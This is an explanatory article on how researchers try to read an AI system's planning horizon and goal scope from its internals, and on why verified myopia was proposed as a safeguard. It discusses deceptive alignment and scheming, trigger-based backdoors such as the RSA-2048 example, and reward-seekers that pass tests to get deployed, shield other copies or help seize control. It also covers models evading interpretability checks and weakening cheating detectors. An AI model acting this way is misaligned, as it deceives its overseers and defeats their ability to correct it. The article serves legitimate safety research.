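# Reading an AI system's planning horizon and the time scope of its goals from its internals

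## Three meanings of "horizon": planning depth, discounting and goal scope

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, and researchers can record every number along the way. Interpretability researchers try to work out from those numbers what the network is computing. They would like to learn, among other things, how far into the future a system's computation and goals extend. For example, they might ask whether a language model has already settled on the end of a sentence when it writes the beginning, whether a game-playing program weighs a late loss as heavily as an early one, or whether an AI assistant's goals end with the present task. The practical motive is safety, because some proposals for safe AI rely on systems that are verifiably short-sighted.

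The word "horizon" covers at least three separate quantities. *Planning depth* is how many steps ahead a system represents future words, moves or states and uses them in its present computation. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. *Goal scope* is the period of time and the set of training episodes whose outcomes the system's goal is about.

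Terminology varies between authors. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses "time horizon" for the future moment at which an agent evaluates outcomes and "temporal scope" for the interval over which it weighs them. In capability tests, "time horizon" instead means how long a task a model can finish.

### Planning depth

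A chess program that considers its own move, the opponent's reply and its answer to that reply has a planning depth of three moves. Conventional chess engines do this with an explicit search procedure that tries continuations one by one. A neural network without a search procedure might do something similar within its layers, but the moves it plays are not enough to show whether it does.

The length of a task is a poor guide to how far ahead an agent must plan. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) collected 155 environments from common benchmarks (Atari games, generated game levels and small grid mazes), with time limits of 10 to 200 steps, and computed a complete table of states for each. They then tested a crude rule that chooses the action with the highest average total reward if all later actions are random.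 This rule is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. One step of look-ahead is enough in those environments, even though the rewards may be many steps away and the calculations used no discounting (γ = 1).

Laidlaw and colleagues call their measure of required look-ahead the "effective horizon", a phrase that already had a different meaning in discounting. Their measure is a property of the environment, so a given agent may look further ahead than its task requires, or less far.

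### Discounting

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual statement of its objective is the discounted return. If R_k is the reward that arrives after k steps of delay, the return is

G = R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + … = Σ γ^k R_k

An agent with γ = 0 values only the immediate reward R_0. Sutton and Barto (2018) call such an agent "myopic" in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. As γ approaches 1, late rewards count nearly as much as early ones.

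An exercise in the book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the effect. An agent keeps returning to one state, where it can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. A round trip is therefore worth 1 to the left and 2γ to the right, so the best choice is left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above 0.5.

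The *effective horizon* of a discount factor γ is the number of steps beyond which rewards count for little. The usual rule of thumb is 1/(1−γ), the discounted return when the reward is 1 at every step, which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The cutoff is rough, since with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its weight.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an exact version, in which the horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining weights add up to no more than a small chosen share ε of the total. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up. With ε = 10%, the horizon is 22 steps for γ = 0.9 and 230 for γ = 0.99. By the same arithmetic, a single reward 22 steps away keeps about 10% of its weight under γ = 0.9 (0.9²² ≈ 0.098) and about 80% under γ = 0.99 (0.99²² ≈ 0.80).

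This kind of discounting is exponential because each further step multiplies the weight by the same number. People, monkeys, rats and pigeons seem to discount hyperbolically instead. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites a large body of experiments whose results fit the curve 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay and k here is a constant that sets the steepness.

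In their example, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today. But many of the same people would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. An exponential discounter can't switch like this, because each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same fraction. With γ = 0.9 per day, the agent takes the earlier sum both times, and with γ = 0.95 it waits both times. Under a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2, the first day of delay reduces the value by about 17%, while the step from day 365 to day 366 reduces it by about 0.3%.

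The tails differ even more. If an exponential and a hyperbolic curve both fall to 10% after 22 steps, then after 220 steps the hyperbolic weight is still about 1%, while the exponential weight is below one ten-billionth. The sum of hyperbolic weights over an endless future does not converge, so Leike's formula gives no effective horizon for them.

Fedus and colleagues also explain where the two shapes might come from, building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou. Suppose an agent discounts only because it may not survive to collect its reward. If the risk per step is constant and known, the chance of surviving t steps is γ^t, which gives exponential discounting. If the agent is unsure how large the risk is, its average chance of survival falls more slowly, because surviving a long time suggests that the risk is low. One particular probability distribution over the risk gives exactly 1/(1+kt).

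### Far-sighted without looking far

Planning depth and discounting can vary independently because an agent can store the results of long-run reasoning and look them up. It stores them in a *value function*, which gives the expected discounted future reward from each state. The value of a state is defined recursively as the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of this on a grid of 25 cells. One cell, A, gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a cell four steps below it, from which the agent can walk back and collect the reward again. A full circuit takes five steps. With γ = 0.9, the value of A is 10 + 10(0.9⁵) + 10(0.9¹⁰) + …, or about 24.4. An agent in the corner beside A only has to compare the stored values of the neighbouring cells, 24.4 and 19.8, and step towards the larger. It never represents the circuit,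 but its choice reflects rewards 5, 10 and 15 steps further on. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the value of A to about 204. This makes the agent more far-sighted by changing only the stored values, and it still looks exactly one step ahead.

The reverse combination is also possible. A program that searches 20 moves ahead with γ = 0.5 gives a reward at the end of its search about one millionth of full weight, so that reward hardly affects which move it chooses.

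A chess program is a large-scale example of the grid agent. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 270 million parameters trained to predict the chess engine Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. The training data contained about 15 billion of these estimates, for positions from 10 million human games. To play, the program picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does no search, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. It fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for DeepMind's AlphaZero with search.

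The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so a quicker mate did not score higher. In won positions, the program sometimes switched between winning plans and occasionally failed to win. A discount factor slightly below 1 would have ranked the faster mate higher.

This network may still have a planning depth greater than zero. Ruoss and colleagues removed explicit search from the program, but they point out that a network may learn to carry out steps of a search across its layers. Performance improved with more layers, up to about 16. Experiments on the hidden activity of such networks are needed to find out whether they look ahead internally.

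### Goal scope

The natural reward for a chess-playing agent is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Each game is one *episode*, meaning that training adds up the reward over that game and uses the total to adjust the model. The next game then starts afresh. A network trained this way could compute many moves ahead, give a win on move 80 the same weight as a win on move 20, and have a goal that doesn't extend beyond the current game.

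A discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later outcomes, whereas limiting a goal to the episode gives outcomes after the episode no weight. Leike's framework includes this cut-off as a special case, a finite horizon in which every step up to some time m counts equally and later steps count for nothing. If an episode lasts 200 steps and γ = 1, step 200 has full weight and step 201 has none. An agent with γ = 0.9 whose goal extends past the episode still gives about 10% weight to an outcome 22 steps away, even if the episode ends in five steps. Steep discounting therefore doesn't guarantee that a goal stays within the episode, and a goal that does stay within it may involve no discounting. Scope also depends on more than time, since an outcome in another episode running at the same moment is outside the present episode without being later.

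The reward rule describes what training selects for, but the goal a trained model ends up with, if it has one, may be different. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model that training rewards for collecting gold coins. The model might come to want gold coins, the reward itself, or, if coins were the only gold things around during training, gold objects in general. Each of these goals can be confined to the episode. But the model might instead have a goal about what happens after the episode, and collect coins only because scoring well in training serves that goal. A model with any of these goals would collect the coins during training.

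### The inside of a transformer

Most of the evidence on these three quantities comes from transformers, the network design behind today's leading language models and several of the strongest chess networks. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for each new token. This procedure doesn't require the model to work out any later token in advance.

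During a run, each token position has its own list of numbers, which the model's layers update in turn. The list at a given layer and position is called a *hidden state*. An operation called attention lets each position use information from the hidden states of other positions (in a language model, only earlier ones).

A *feature* is a direction or unit in this space of numbers that responds to one recognisable concept. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, extracted features from a Leela Chess Zero network. One feature is active on squares that hold an enemy knight, and another on squares that the player's bishop can reach.

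A *probe* is a small model, often linear, trained to predict some quantity from a network's hidden states. If it succeeds on new examples, the quantity is *decodable*. Two other tools change the network's activity. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other and check whether the output changes. In *steering*, they add a chosen vector to the hidden states to push behaviour in one direction. Lin and colleagues steered by adding or subtracting a single feature's direction and recorded how the probability of a particular chess move changed.

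### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain some information, but not that the network uses it to produce its output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image-recognition transformer trained to count black shapes, and found both hidden states that a probe could decode but that had no effect on the answer, and hidden states that affected the answer but that a probe decoded poorly. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches that held the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' hidden states didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but copying one patch's hidden state from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2.

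Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small networks that had to close nested brackets in the right order, a task in which the relevant facts are known exactly. Probes could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, but deleting the directions the probes relied on barely affected the networks' performance. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a randomly chosen link.

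Calling the depth information "unused" may be too strong, because further tests on the inputs to the attention step indicated that it helps direct the link in the first place. A null result from one intervention applies only to that intervention, and these networks had just two layers.

The same gap appears in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into its component features and switched off groups of them. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. When the selection also took each feature's activity into account, switching the features off flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied choices between sooner and later rewards. Their probe worked best at layer 26 of a language model, while steering worked best at layers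 19 to 22.

Planning depth, by definition, requires that a system both represent a future step and use it. A probe that predicts a word five tokens early shows only that the model represents the word. Discounting and goal scope are even harder to read from internals, because a model can represent that a bond matures in ten years, or that its work will have effects next year, without giving either fact any weight in what it does.

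## Why researchers want to verify that a system is short-sighted

The case for short-sighted systems starts from a worry about deception. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model does well in training because it is trying to look the way its trainers want, for the sake of some other aim. He borrowed an analogy from another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large company and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, while others want control of the company for their own purposes and pretend to be helpful until they have it. In training, a deceptive model behaves just like a well-meaning one, so trainers can't tell them apart by watching their behaviour.

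Suppose a model has a goal that its trainers wouldn't want. If it pursues that goal during training, it will score badly and training will change the model. If it behaves as the trainers wish, it makes less progress toward the goal now, but it keeps the goal and can pursue it after training. The benefit of deception comes entirely later, so a model that gives no weight to later outcomes has no reason to deceive. If researchers could confirm that a model is short-sighted in this sense, they could rule out deception without having to observe the model deceiving.

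*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the weak points of this argument, illustrates the trade with a button. An agent that presses it gets a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Not pressing it represents deception, because the agent gives up reward now to get more later. An agent that cares only about the present episode always presses the button.

An agent that cares slightly about the next episode may press it too. If the next episode has weight w relative to the present one, pressing is worth 1 − 10w, so the agent refrains once w is above 0.1. If the later loss were 1,000 instead of 10, it would refrain once w was above 0.001. The gain from successful deception could be enormous, so steep discounting is a weak safeguard, and the argument needs a weight of zero.

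### Three ranges of concern

If a stamp-collecting AI gets a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day, one episode is one day. *Per-step myopia* means caring only about the outcome of the present step (γ = 0). A collector with per-step myopia would pick up a stamp within reach but wouldn't cross town to a shop full of stamps, because the walk itself yields no stamps. *Episodic myopia* means caring about nothing that happens after the present episode. A collector with episodic myopia would walk to the shop but wouldn't order stamps that arrive tomorrow. A collector with a *beyond-episode goal* would place the order, even if it took an hour out of today's collecting.

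Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, describes a model whose only goal is to maximise the return credited to its current action. This is close to per-step myopia but not strictly the same, because the return can include later rewards from the same episode. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, every action has the same return and the model behaves just like one whose goal is to maximise reward over the whole episode.

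### Checking for myopia instead of deception

Around 2020, Hubinger turned the deception argument into a research agenda. Training would begin with a model too weak to deceive. As the model grew, an overseer with interpretability tools would grade its internal processes as well as its behaviour. Training would select against any model that the overseer couldn't show to meet some condition that rules out deception. The leading candidate for that condition was myopia.

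Hubinger had several reasons for not looking for deception directly. A deceptive model would try to hide its deception from the check, and a model that passed might become deceptive later. Penalising the deception that the overseer found during training might also teach the model to hide it better.

Hubinger later stated the requirements formally. For a model M, let S(M) mean that M is not deceptive, A(M) that M is acceptable (here, myopic) and O(M) that the overseer judges M to be acceptable. Two basic conditions must hold for every model:

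A(M) ⇒ S(M)

S(M) and O(M) ⇒ A(M)

Every myopic model must be non-deceptive, and the overseer must be correct whenever it judges a non-deceptive model to be myopic. The overseer doesn't have to be right about deceptive models, which might fool it, so training must never produce one.

Hubinger wanted a buffer between acceptable and deceptive models, so that a single training step could not turn one into the other. A model would first have to lose its myopia while still being honest, and at that stage the overseer could notice and training could push it back. But the buffer also rules out models that are far-sighted but harmless, so Hubinger added that the best acceptable model must perform nearly as well as the best non-deceptive one, and that the checks must not make training much harder.

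Hubinger stopped work on the agenda before finishing it, and the people who published the draft noted that his views had since shifted. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), he emphasized the tools themselves, calling transparency the least replaceable of the conditions he thought necessary and the least likely to be met by default.

### Myopic agents that refrain anyway

Some myopic models may be deceptive. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes agents that care only about the current episode and still refuse to press the button.

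One such agent expects the agent in the previous episode to reason as it does and so make the same choice. If they all press, each gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. The agent therefore refrains for the sake of its own reward in the present episode, even though its choice can't affect what its predecessor did.

Another agent is unsure where it is in time. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent thinks there is a chance q that it is one of them. The expected value of pressing is then 1 − 10q, so the agent doesn't press if q is above 10%. A model that can't tell training from deployment could be deceptive for a similar reason, even if it doesn't care about the future.

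Training may remove the first problem. Redwood Research (2026) argues that a reward-seeking model that cooperated with other episodes would sometimes give up reward in its own episode, so training would reduce its tendency to cooperate. This requires training tasks in which cooperation lowers the reward for the current episode. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same argument but still worries about agents that are unsure where they are, because training may put little or no pressure on how they reason under that uncertainty.

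According to the essay, myopia also doesn't determine what the agent wants. An agent could have the short-term goal of not pressing the button. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so a proof of myopia wouldn't show what the goal is. The essay describes such goals as unlikely to matter in practice, partly because a goal like "do well in training" seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives.

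### Where an episode ends

The meaning of episodic myopia depends on where an episode begins and ends, and Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update to the model can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

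Carlsmith describes a test by David Krueger and colleagues (2020) that can reveal a mismatch between the episode developers have in mind and the one training incentivises. Each day, an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If developers call each day an episode but training produces agents that give, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

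The result depended on the training method. Simple policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, produced agents that kept the reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate, sometimes produced agents that gave the reward away, even though the researchers had set it to ignore rewards in later episodes. Carlsmith reproduces results for five Q-learning agents, of which three learned to keep the reward and two gave it away almost 90% of the time.

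An extra layer of selection can also lengthen the incentivised episode. Suppose developers train 100 stamp-collecting AIs with daily rewards, and every 50 days replace the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. The copying favours AIs that do well over many days, including any that give up stamps today to have more next week. Krueger and colleagues found that a form of this selection did favour giving up immediate reward for more later. Carlsmith expects such selection to have a much weaker effect than the ordinary training updates, at least in some set-ups.

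*Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, regardless of when they occur. If developers ask a model at the end of a task whether it cheated, and reward that answer separately, the transcript contains two episodes. If several copies of a model work on a project and share one reward, their transcripts form a single episode. A verifier would therefore have to know how training assigned rewards to determine what "beyond the episode" means for a given model.

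### Why a goal can outlast its reward

The length of an episode doesn't determine the time scope of the model's goal, even when researchers know that length exactly. Suppose the model in Carlsmith's gold-coin example gets reward only for coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If nothing it does in training affects later coins, both goals produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The training updates don't respond to anything after the ten minutes, so later consequences can't make them favour one goal over the other.

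Something else then determines which goal the model learns. It might be simplicity, since a goal about all time needs no end date. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for a few billion years and so can't have selected for concern about the next trillion, yet some people do aim at outcomes that far away. Training can also leave a goal open in respects other than time. In a real example cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

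A long-term goal may not survive training, because a model that gives up coins now to get more after the ten minutes loses reward, and training corrects it. Carlsmith calls this the most basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals, and it applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month. He still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because they get a model used to reasoning about distant consequences. The argument also does not apply to a model that hides its long-term goal and does what training rewards.

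Sometimes a model with a long-term goal earns more reward than one with a short-term goal. Developers who want a model to increase a company's profit over a year can't run many year-long episodes, so they might reward each short piece of work according to how much they think it will help. A model that pursued long-term profit could then score very well. Carlsmith counts long-term profit here as a beyond-episode goal, even though the developers wanted the model to have it, because the reward depends on their forecast and not on the actual profit.

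Training can also favour longer horizons because deception can raise a system's score. Suppose a myopic stamp collector wants only blue stamps, while training rewards stamps of every colour. It passes up other stamps and scores poorly. If an update made it care about all future blue stamps, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training, which would raise its score, so that it could avoid being changed and pursue blue ones later. Making it value every colour would also raise the score, but lengthening its horizon might be a smaller change to the network. In this scenario, training removes the myopia that was supposed to prevent deception.

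### Whose reward counts

A model might also come to want reward itself, and the scope of that goal would depend on whose reward it wants. A 2026 analysis describes an on-episode reward-seeker as wanting only the reward that training will use to reinforce its present actions. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger group, such as every running copy of the same model. The two motives differ mainly in what the system counts as itself.

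An AI that seeks reward only within the current episode gains nothing from being deployed, so it has little reason to hide its goals from developers. An AI that seeks reward beyond the episode might behave well during tests in order to be deployed, cover for other copies of itself, or help them take control.

For models in the near future, the analysis tentatively gives these probabilities:

| Type of reward-seeker | Probability |
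|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, protecting its goal by behaving well in training | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without protecting its goal | 20% |

They are a personal judgement, and they assume that the model is a reward-seeker of one of these three types.

The main reason for favouring the on-episode type, which cares only about reward within the current episode, is that training episodes may increasingly interact. For example, a model might have to report in one episode whether it cheated in an earlier one. Hiding the cheating could help it earn more reward in future but would lower its score on the report. Copies that share a codebase but are rewarded separately face a similar choice, because helping another copy takes effort. In both cases, training would penalise the model for caring about the whole group of episodes or copies, and removing that concern might take only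 a small change to the model's sense of self. According to the analysis, near-future models also probably won't be good at protecting their goals.

Several considerations suggest that models might instead develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Training text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers train models to have a consistent character. Much current training also keeps episodes separate, so it might not penalize such goals. A model that protects its goal is more likely to pass developers' tests, and models whose goals are limited to the episode might develop broader ones after deployment.

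There is little direct evidence of how far ahead models' goals extend. Researchers built a model to cheat for reward, then asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though the detector would not judge the current episode. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

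### What a verifier would have to show

A single example is enough to refute myopia. A model isn't episodically myopic if its behaviour changes when only its expectations about events after the episode change, and no benefit within the episode explains the difference. A probe alone can't supply such an example, because even if the model uses the information the probe finds, it may do so only because its present task requires reasoning about next month.

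Establishing myopia requires showing that no such example exists, on any input and in any part of the network. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* calls this kind of understanding worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means choosing one component and working out what it does. Hubinger wrote in an earlier proposal, *Automating Auditing* (2021), that most work on transparency tools was of this kind. Explaining most of a network's components wouldn't establish myopia, because a long-term goal could be in the rest or arise from how the explained parts interact.

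Testing behaviour falls short for a reason that Hubinger worked out with some simple probability. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all of n tests, every value of its failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and deployment resembles the tests. The chance of at least one failure in m later uses is then

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, this comes to about 1% for 10,000 uses and about 50% for a million.

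A deceptive model would also break the assumption that deployment resembles the tests. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number from a public factoring challenge. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester who can't factor the number can't produce the trigger. For such reasons, Hubinger argued in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) that verification has to check a property of the model's internal workings. Confirming a purely behavioural property would mean testing every input, and behaviour may not reveal an agent's discount rate.

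A model that was short-sighted when researchers checked it may not stay that way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how one copy of a model could develop an ambitious goal during deployment, perhaps because someone gave it an especially ambitious task. The goal could then spread to other copies through shared memory or further training, so it might need to arise only once.

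### Whether myopia is the right thing to check

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Hubinger's 2019 essay that myopia has the "wrong shape". In his view, deception comes from an incentive to gain power and defect later, so researchers should verify that a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Krueger replied that balancing the penalty correctly against the objective might be difficult.

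Hubinger answered that how myopia affects a model's usefulness depends on the training scheme. If a model learns to imitate a human who can consult it, a far-sighted model might give the human a blank answer to make the human easier to predict. A myopic model would be more useful because it would try only to match the human as closely as possible.

Abram Demski, also in the comments, worried that a short-sighted system could still seek power within its time limit. A system that cares only about the next second might use up the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped it in the other half. Episodic myopia also gives less protection as episodes get longer. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a takeover as unlikely when reward arrives after one small task, but much more plausible if the model regards its whole deployment as one long episode.

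Using the check in training raises a further difficulty. Suppose interpretability tools indicate that a model cares about gold coins, and trainers penalise that reading. They might get a model that no longer cares about coins, or one that still does but in a form the tools miss. Hubinger replies that the tools only have to work while the model is still honest. Training might then overfit to their readings, but the model wouldn't be trying to trick anyone, and he considers this kind of overfitting solvable. His reply depends on the buffer, and in 2022 he said there had been essentially no progress on tools that still work when models are trained against them.

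Redwood Research sees a similar risk in ordinary safety testing. Reward-seekers may be fairly easy to notice, for instance because they seize control of their own reward when given the chance. If developers train against every case they notice, they may be left with models whose goal is lasting influence and that will give up reward to keep it. Developers can keep some tests out of training, but those tests may keep detecting misaligned models, and competition would tempt developers to train against those tests too.

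### Far-sighted work from a short-sighted goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a myopic system could do the most important work. In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he gives the example of an AI that designs a nanotechnological system. The design has to have coherent effects over hours and days, so the task requires looking that far ahead however the AI is built.

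Hubinger, who wrote the essay, agreed that the work involves looking far ahead but denied that the goal has to be long-term. His example is a model whose only goal is to output what a process called HCH would output. In HCH, a human answers questions with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of that human with assistants of their own. The model might have to reason at length about distant consequences to predict HCH's answer, even though its goal is only to match that answer. On this view, finding a years-long plan inside a network would show how far ahead the network plans, but not whether its goals extend that far.

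A commenter called dxu, arguing from his understanding of Yudkowsky's position, replied that this only moves the problem to the process being imitated. If that process plans for the long term, a faithful copy inherits any tendency to deceive, and a copy too crude to inherit it would also lose the ability to plan. Hubinger answered that the solution is to imitate a process that isn't deceptive, but conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough and that a more powerful myopic objective would have to replace it. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) proposes a more practical approach, combining training that optimises over a short horizon with a reward that reflects a far-sighted judgement of each step.

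## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a discount rate

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each state, or a record of its choices. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a policy from a reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off distance, traffic, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the fitted function improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

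Economists study the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In both fields, the observer has to make assumptions about how the agent's rewards lead to its actions, including how steeply it discounts future rewards. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. Researchers do this because a record of choices, however long, fits any discount factor if the observer is free to choose the rewards.

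### A short-sighted twin for every far-sighted agent

The proof takes a few lines. An agent's *action value* Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the highest action value available there, and E is the average over the possible next states. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

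A second agent could have γ = 0 and receive the first agent's action value, Q(s,a), as its immediate reward for taking action a in state s. It gives later rewards no weight, so its action values equal the first agent's, and the two agents make the same choice in every state.

The agent on the 25-cell grid described earlier has such a twin. In the corner beside cell A, the action value is about 22.0 (0.9 × 24.4) for a step towards A and about 17.8 for a step down. The twin receives 22.0 and 17.8 as immediate rewards for those steps. It walks to A as reliably as the original, although it gives no weight to the 10 points it will collect there.

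The agent's occasional mistakes don't help the observer. In the standard model of noisy choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where σ sets the amount of noise. For a given σ, this probability depends only on Q, so the twin makes the same mistakes equally often. Rawat and Rust describe the far-sighted decision rule as "isomorphic" to a one-off choice in which Q takes the place of the reward.

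The same trick works for any other discount factor γ′. Set the new reward to

r′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ′ E[V(s′)]

Adding back the discounted future value gives Q(s,a) again. Abbring and Daljord use a version of this result from earlier work in econometrics, in which every discount factor that is at least 0 and less than 1 fits the choices, each with its own set of rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't rule out explanations that may look contrived, such as the twin, by preferring simple ones. They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. One of their degenerate pairs combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. They measure a pair's complexity by the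 length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and a few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into one for the degenerate pair. The degenerate pair is therefore always almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

This argument is partly informal and assumes a reasonable programming language, but it also applies to the Q-value twin. The shortest description of a chess player's twin might be a program that computes the far-sighted player's action values and uses them as rewards. That program would still do the far-sighted calculation, but as part of computing the reward.

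### Two choices worked through

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a larger reward three steps away, and it waits. The later reward may be worth 2 to it, with γ = 0.9, so that waiting is worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46. It may instead be worth 10, with γ = 0.5, so that waiting is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25. The effective horizon is 10 steps in the first case and 2 in the second. If the later reward were worth 1,000, the agent would wait with any γ above 0.1.

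If the observer knows that the later reward is worth 2, the choice does reveal something: γ must be above about 0.79. It's tempting to conclude that, with known rewards, the agent that waits is always the more patient one. A fork in Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, is a counterexample. The left branch gives 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted return is

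50γ − 50γ²

The right branch is worth more than the left branch's 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with γ = 0.1 goes left because it heavily discounts the later gain of 50. An agent with γ = 0.9 also goes left, because it gives nearly as much weight to the loss that follows as to the gain. The right branch is worth exactly 4.5 to both agents. If one agent goes left and another goes right, an observer who knows every reward still can't tell which agent is more patient.

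### Discounting that is not exponential

So far, both agents have discounted exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer can infer about agents that don't. The paper uses a gym membership to illustrate the switch in preferences described earlier. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, enjoying the benefits gives +30, and going home at any point gives 0. The agent discounts hyperbolically, weighting the three steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

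At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. What the agent does depends on how it handles this conflict:

- A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naïve* agent buys the membership and then goes home.
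- A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it never buys the membership.

One reward function and one discount function thus produce three different behaviours, and an observer has to assume which kind of agent is acting.

Skalse and Abate then assume that the observer knows the discount function, the environment and the exact probability of every action, and that every episode ends within a limited number of steps. Even then, for naïve and sophisticated agents, the observer can recover the rewards only up to a shift that adds the same amount to the values of all actions in a state, because such a shift doesn't change the agent's choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the equivalent result for exponential discounting.

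This leftover ambiguity matters when the observer wants to know what the agent would do if it discounted differently. If the two discount functions give the next step different weights, then in nearly every environment of this kind, whatever the true reward is, another reward fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour under the second function. If the functions differ only in the weights they give later steps, this still happens in at least one environment. The results also apply to an agent that gives full weight to the next n steps and none to anything after them. This resembles limiting a goal to the episode, except that the cut-off moves forward with each step. An observer therefore can't learn a model's rewards from its short-sighted behaviour and then work out what it would do with a longer horizon.

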